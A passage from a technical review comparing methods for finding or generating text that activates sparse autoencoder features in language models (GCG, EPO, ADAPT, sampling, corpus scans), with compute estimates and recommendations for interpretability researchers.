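Among the older methods, GCG was strongest in early layers and BEAST was slightly ahead in the last layers. They tended to fail on different features. ADAPT starts with a beam search and continues with gradient swaps, which probably explains why its results were steadier across layers.

The methods did not use equal compute. If the published setting of 32 candidates applies to each text, GCG and EPO each evaluated about 0.1 million tokens per feature, BEAST about 0.2 million, and ADAPT between 0.2 and 0.3 million. Some of ADAPT's lead over GCG and EPO could therefore come from trying more texts. ADAPT beat BEAST on 84% of features, and compute can't explain that lead because BEAST evaluated nearly as many tokens.

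EPO also ran for only 50 iterations with six texts, so it scored about an eighth as many tokens as it would have with the settings Thompson and colleagues used.

### Why the two studies disagree about GCG and EPO

EPO beat GCG on 92% of features in ContextBench, but GCG beat EPO on 63% in the ADAPT study. The fluency limits account for part of the difference. In ContextBench, they excluded 182 of GCG's 306 texts, leaving GCG with no eligible text for 22 features, but excluded only 84 of EPO's 838 texts.

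The number of independent attempts probably matters at least as much. In ContextBench, each GCG run improved a single text, so it tried an eighth as many swaps per iteration as EPO. Even without the fluency limits, GCG's texts averaged 2.18 times the dataset maximum, while EPO's averaged 3.33, even though EPO deliberately keeps some weak, fluent texts that lower its average. These averages mix scores from before and after the SAE's threshold, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

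The ADAPT study ran GCG on six texts separately and kept the best. EPO had the same number of texts and candidates, but its texts competed with each other. Cardoso and colleagues describe EPO as similar to a single GCG run that uses the rest of its compute on fluent variations of one text. If a single run often gets stuck, the best of six separate runs should beat EPO.

The ADAPT study's choice of layers also favoured GCG. Half of the study's features came from layers 3, 7 and 11, whereas ContextBench's Gemma features all came from layer 15 or above, where GCG does worse.

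EPO is the better choice for fluent text, while several independent GCG runs are reasonable if gibberish is acceptable. The studies don't show whether ADAPT or EPO-Inpainting is better. ADAPT beat EPO more often than EPO-Inpainting did, but the two comparisons used different features, text lengths and scoring rules.

### Generated text against a corpus scan

The ContextBench result against corpus passages depends on a loose fluency limit and on which passages Neuronpedia stores, so it is less decisive than it looks. When Thompson and colleagues applied a stricter fluency limit to random directions, their corpus scan slightly outperformed EPO.

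On the "example" neuron, EPO reached activations 1 to 1.5 units higher than the top 64 passages from 500 million tokens of the Pile. This result pools 60 runs, which together scored about 55 million tokens, a ninth as many as the scan of the Pile. A single run would be much less reliable. EPO also activated neuron 1000 in layer 3 more strongly than the best corpus passage, which had an activation of 4.6.

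### Reinforcement learning on protein features

Trained generators have no head-to-head result on text. The closest test used proteins, which a language model can write one amino acid at a time. Liu, Ibarraran and colleagues (2026), in *Generative modeling of intrinsically disordered protein regions by reinforcing sparse autoencoder features*, trained an SAE on a model of this kind. For each of eight biological functions, they chose the 30 features that were most over-represented in proteins with that function. They then trained the generator with the reward

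R(y) = (share of the 30 features that fire anywhere in y) − [(L − L₀)/L₀]² − [(H − H₀)/H₀]²,

where L is the length of sequence y, H is the entropy of its mix of amino acids, and L₀ and H₀ are target values. The entropy term discourages sequences that repeat a few amino acids. A KL penalty kept the generator close to the original model, and a frozen copy of that model supplied the activations.

After training, the generated sequences activated 90% of the targeted features on average. Steering with the sum of the features' decoder directions activated 24%, and fine-tuning on natural proteins with the right function activated 15%. The natural proteins activated 21%. When the researchers combined two sets of features, the generator activated about 53 of the 60 features in the same sequence.

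This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can activate chosen SAE features under a clean re-read, but weaker evidence that it can activate a single sparse feature in text. Natural proteins activate about six of the 30 targets, so the reward probably distinguishes better sequences from worse ones early in training. A generator aimed at one sparse feature in text does not get that early signal.

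The trained sequences also contained far more triggers than natural ones. One short motif associated with switching genes off appeared more than five times per sequence, compared with 0.6 times in natural proteins. A text generator trained the same way might write sentences full of phrases like "i.e. for example", which would help find a strong activation but would be a poor guide to ordinary language.

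### Compute for the search methods

The simplest common unit of compute is one token passing once through the subject model, with a backward pass counting as two more forward passes. This unit doesn't account for differences in model size and understates the time needed to generate text, because a GPU can process finished text faster than it can generate new text token by token.

With Thompson and colleagues' settings, EPO scores 300 × 8 × 32 texts of 12 tokens, or about 0.92 million tokens per run. Computing the gradients adds less than 10%. A run on Pythia-12B took about 200 seconds on one RTX A6000 GPU, or about 4,600 tokens per second.

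The ContextBench runs were longer. Each iteration took 1.05 seconds on the same type of GPU with the much smaller Gemma 2 2B, so three runs of 150 iterations took nearly eight minutes per feature. If EPO tried 32 swaps per text, as in the original settings, it processed about 4.1 million tokens per feature. By the published timings, the helper models would add little time, with LLaDA adding about 17 seconds per feature to EPO-Inpainting and GPT-4o about a minute to EPO-Assist.

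Cardoso and colleagues report that an individual run takes about 80 seconds on an NVIDIA A40. This is less than half the time of an original EPO run, but the GPUs, models and text lengths differed, so the token counts are a better way to compare compute.

### Estimates for the other methods

No one has measured how much compute the other methods need on a feature. The estimates below are for collecting 50 activating texts of 50 tokens each, for a feature that fires on 1 token in 10,000, independently at each token. MCMC needs a different measure because a chain produces many versions of the same trigger.

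| Method | Estimated tokens | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Rejection or best-of-n | 0.5 million | Samples come from the subject model without a prompt |
| Prompting with a description | 0.01 to 0.03 million | 16% to 58% of texts succeed |
| PPLM | 0.05 to 0.55 million | 3 updates per token, 5% to 50% of texts succeed |
| FUDGE for one feature | 500 million | 10 million training texts |
| FUDGE shared by 16,384 features | 0.04 million | The same training texts serve every feature, half of the outputs succeed |
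| Sequential Monte Carlo without look-ahead | 0.8 million | 200 texts per run, one independent trigger per successful run |
| MCMC | 0.4 to 1.3 million per change of trigger | 12-token text, activation of 8, β = 1 |
| Generator trained for one feature | 20 to 100 million | 1,000 to 5,000 updates with 64 texts each |

The estimate for sequential Monte Carlo is higher than for plain sampling because a 10,000-token run finds a trigger only 63% of the time, and a run that finds one then fills up with copies of it. The MCMC range depends on whether the program computes a gradient for each edit. Each token from the trained generator counts six times because it takes one pass to generate, one each through the subject model and the prior, and the equivalent of three for the training update.

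The compute estimates in the table depend most on the assumed success rates. No one has measured PPLM's success rate on a feature, and its estimate changes tenfold between the two ends of the assumed range. The estimate for prompting leaves out the compute needed to get a description of the feature. If the description came from a corpus scan, the scan takes far more compute than the prompting.

When a researcher needs only one activating text, plain sampling can take less compute than search. If a feature fires on a fraction d of tokens, sampling takes about 1/d tokens on average to activate it, which is less compute than one original EPO run unless the feature fires on fewer than about 1 token in 900,000. This estimate counts any activation above zero. If the text must reach half the dataset maximum, d should be the much smaller share of tokens that reach that level, so search becomes worthwhile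 for features that fire more often.

### When a corpus scan uses less compute

A scan reads the same C tokens however many features are studied, while a search scores c tokens for each feature, so the scan uses less compute once the number of features exceeds C/c.

| Size of the scan | EPO, original settings (0.92 million) | EPO, ContextBench settings (about 4.1 million) | ADAPT (about 0.25 million) |
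|---|---|---|---|
| 3.1 million tokens | 3 features | fewer than 1 | 13 |
| 100 million tokens | 110 | 24 | 400 |
| 500 million tokens | 540 | 120 | 2,000 |

The two right-hand columns are based on estimated token counts. The smallest scan is the same size as Neuronpedia's scan for one GPT-2 Small SAE.

These thresholds are probably too favourable to search. A single EPO run is unreliable, and using ten per feature would lower the threshold for a 500-million-token scan from 540 features to 54. A GPU also processes long corpus passages more efficiently than batches of very short texts. If the scan handled tokens five times faster, the thresholds would fall by another factor of five, and the 500-million-token scan would take less time than search for as few as 11 features.

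However, a scan only covers the features the researcher chose before running it, unless the program also stores the subject model's vectors, which take up a lot of space. Someone who keeps retraining an SAE or trying new combinations of features may need a new scan each time, so a search that takes a minute or two is more practical for them.

### The methods side by side

Token figures marked "est." are estimates. For sampling, prompting, PPLM, FUDGE and sequential Monte Carlo, they refer to the task of collecting 50 texts.

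| Method | Fluency | Diversity | Tokens per feature | Gradients through the subject model | Evidence on features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus scan | Real text | Broad, within the corpus | 100 to 500 million, shared by all features | No | Standard method for neurons and SAE features |
| Rejection sampling | Same as the prior | Fair sample | 0.5 million (est.) | No | Calculated from firing rates |
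| Prompting | High | Limited by the description | 0.01 to 0.03 million (est.) | No | 16% to 58% of sentences reach half the recorded maximum |
| PPLM | Falls as steps grow | Unknown | 0.05 to 0.55 million (est.) | Yes | None; tested on topic and sentiment |
| FUDGE | Close to the prior | Limited to triggers in the training texts | 500 million, or 0.04 million if shared (est.) | No | None; tested on poetry, topic and formality |
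| Sequential Monte Carlo | Close to the prior | Low for sparse features | 0.8 million (est.) | No | None; tested on toxicity, reviews and code |
| MCMC | Set by β | Usually one trigger per chain | 0.4 to 1.3 million per change of trigger (est.) | Optional | None; tested on sentiment and rare tokens |
| BEAST | No fluency penalty | Low | 0.2 million (est.) | No | 486 SAE features |
| GCG | Often gibberish | One trigger per run | 0.1 million (est.) | Yes | Both comparisons |
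| EPO and its variants | Adjustable | Variations on one text per run | 0.9 to 4.1 million (partly est.) | Yes | Neurons, random directions and SAE features |
| ADAPT | Penalty rises late in the search | At most a few triggers | 0.2 to 0.3 million (est.) | In about half of the iterations | 486 SAE features, plus human ratings |
| Generator for one feature | Set by the KL penalty | Prone to collapse | 20 to 100 million (est.) | No | None on text; sets of 30 features in proteins |
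| Generator for many features | High | Possibly one trigger per feature | About 2 GPU seconds | No | Tested as a writer of descriptions |

### One unexplained feature

If a scan already exists, it makes sense to start by writing a description of the feature from the scan's passages, including some with moderate activations. Testing the description on ten or twenty generated sentences takes almost no compute. If most of them activate the feature, a search is needed only to find other triggers.

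If the sentences fail, or no scan exists, ADAPT is the best-supported choice for finding a trigger. Five runs with different random seeds would take about seven minutes at the published speed, and agreement between them would be much stronger evidence than one high score. For a feature in an early layer, several independent GCG runs may do nearly as well and are simpler to set up. If the researcher needs a readable sentence, EPO-Inpainting is a better choice and takes roughly eight minutes per feature.

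EPO-Assist is useful if the trigger might span several tokens. A smaller helper model than GPT-4o may be enough. In a side test on ContextBench's story task, the GPT-4o mini version beat the GPT-4o version 60% of the time within the fluency limits, because its texts were more fluent.

Each time a trigger turns up, the researcher has to ban it and run the method again. They should also rewrite any gibberish as an ordinary sentence and check that the feature still fires.

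### A fair sample of what activates the feature

Rejection sampling is the best choice because its samples are exact. For a feature that fires on 1 token in a million, collecting 50 texts takes about 50 million tokens. That is about three hours at 4,600 tokens per second, though generation may be slower.

EPO, GCG, ADAPT and beam search are unsuitable however long they run, because they favour the strongest or most probable texts.

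For a very rare feature, sampling from a corpus is the practical substitute. The program should record every passage above the chosen activation threshold and draw from them at random, because a list of the strongest passages would have the same bias as a search. This gives a fair sample of those passages, which may differ from what the model itself would write. For studying the model's own writing, sequential Monte Carlo with a good look-ahead function is the most promising alternative.

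### Thousands of features

Running a separate search for every feature takes too long. One 80-second run for each of the 16,384 features in one Gemma Scope SAE would take about 15 days of GPU time, or about three months with the ContextBench settings. Reading 500 million tokens would take 30 hours at the speed EPO reaches on Pythia-12B, a much larger model.

After the scan, a language model can describe each feature and write ten test sentences from the description. Writing and re-reading the sentences takes about 1,000 tokens per feature, or 16 million for the whole SAE, about 3% of the tokens in the scan. Only features whose sentences fail to activate them need a search. If that is one in five features, ADAPT could cover them in about three days.

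A trained explainer, such as the one He and colleagues built, can replace the language model that writes the descriptions. Their explainer succeeded 27% to 58% of the time, compared with 10% to 31% for Activation Oracles, a model trained to answer general questions about activations. Because the explainer learned from Neuronpedia's descriptions, it can extend an existing scan to more features but can't replace the first scan.
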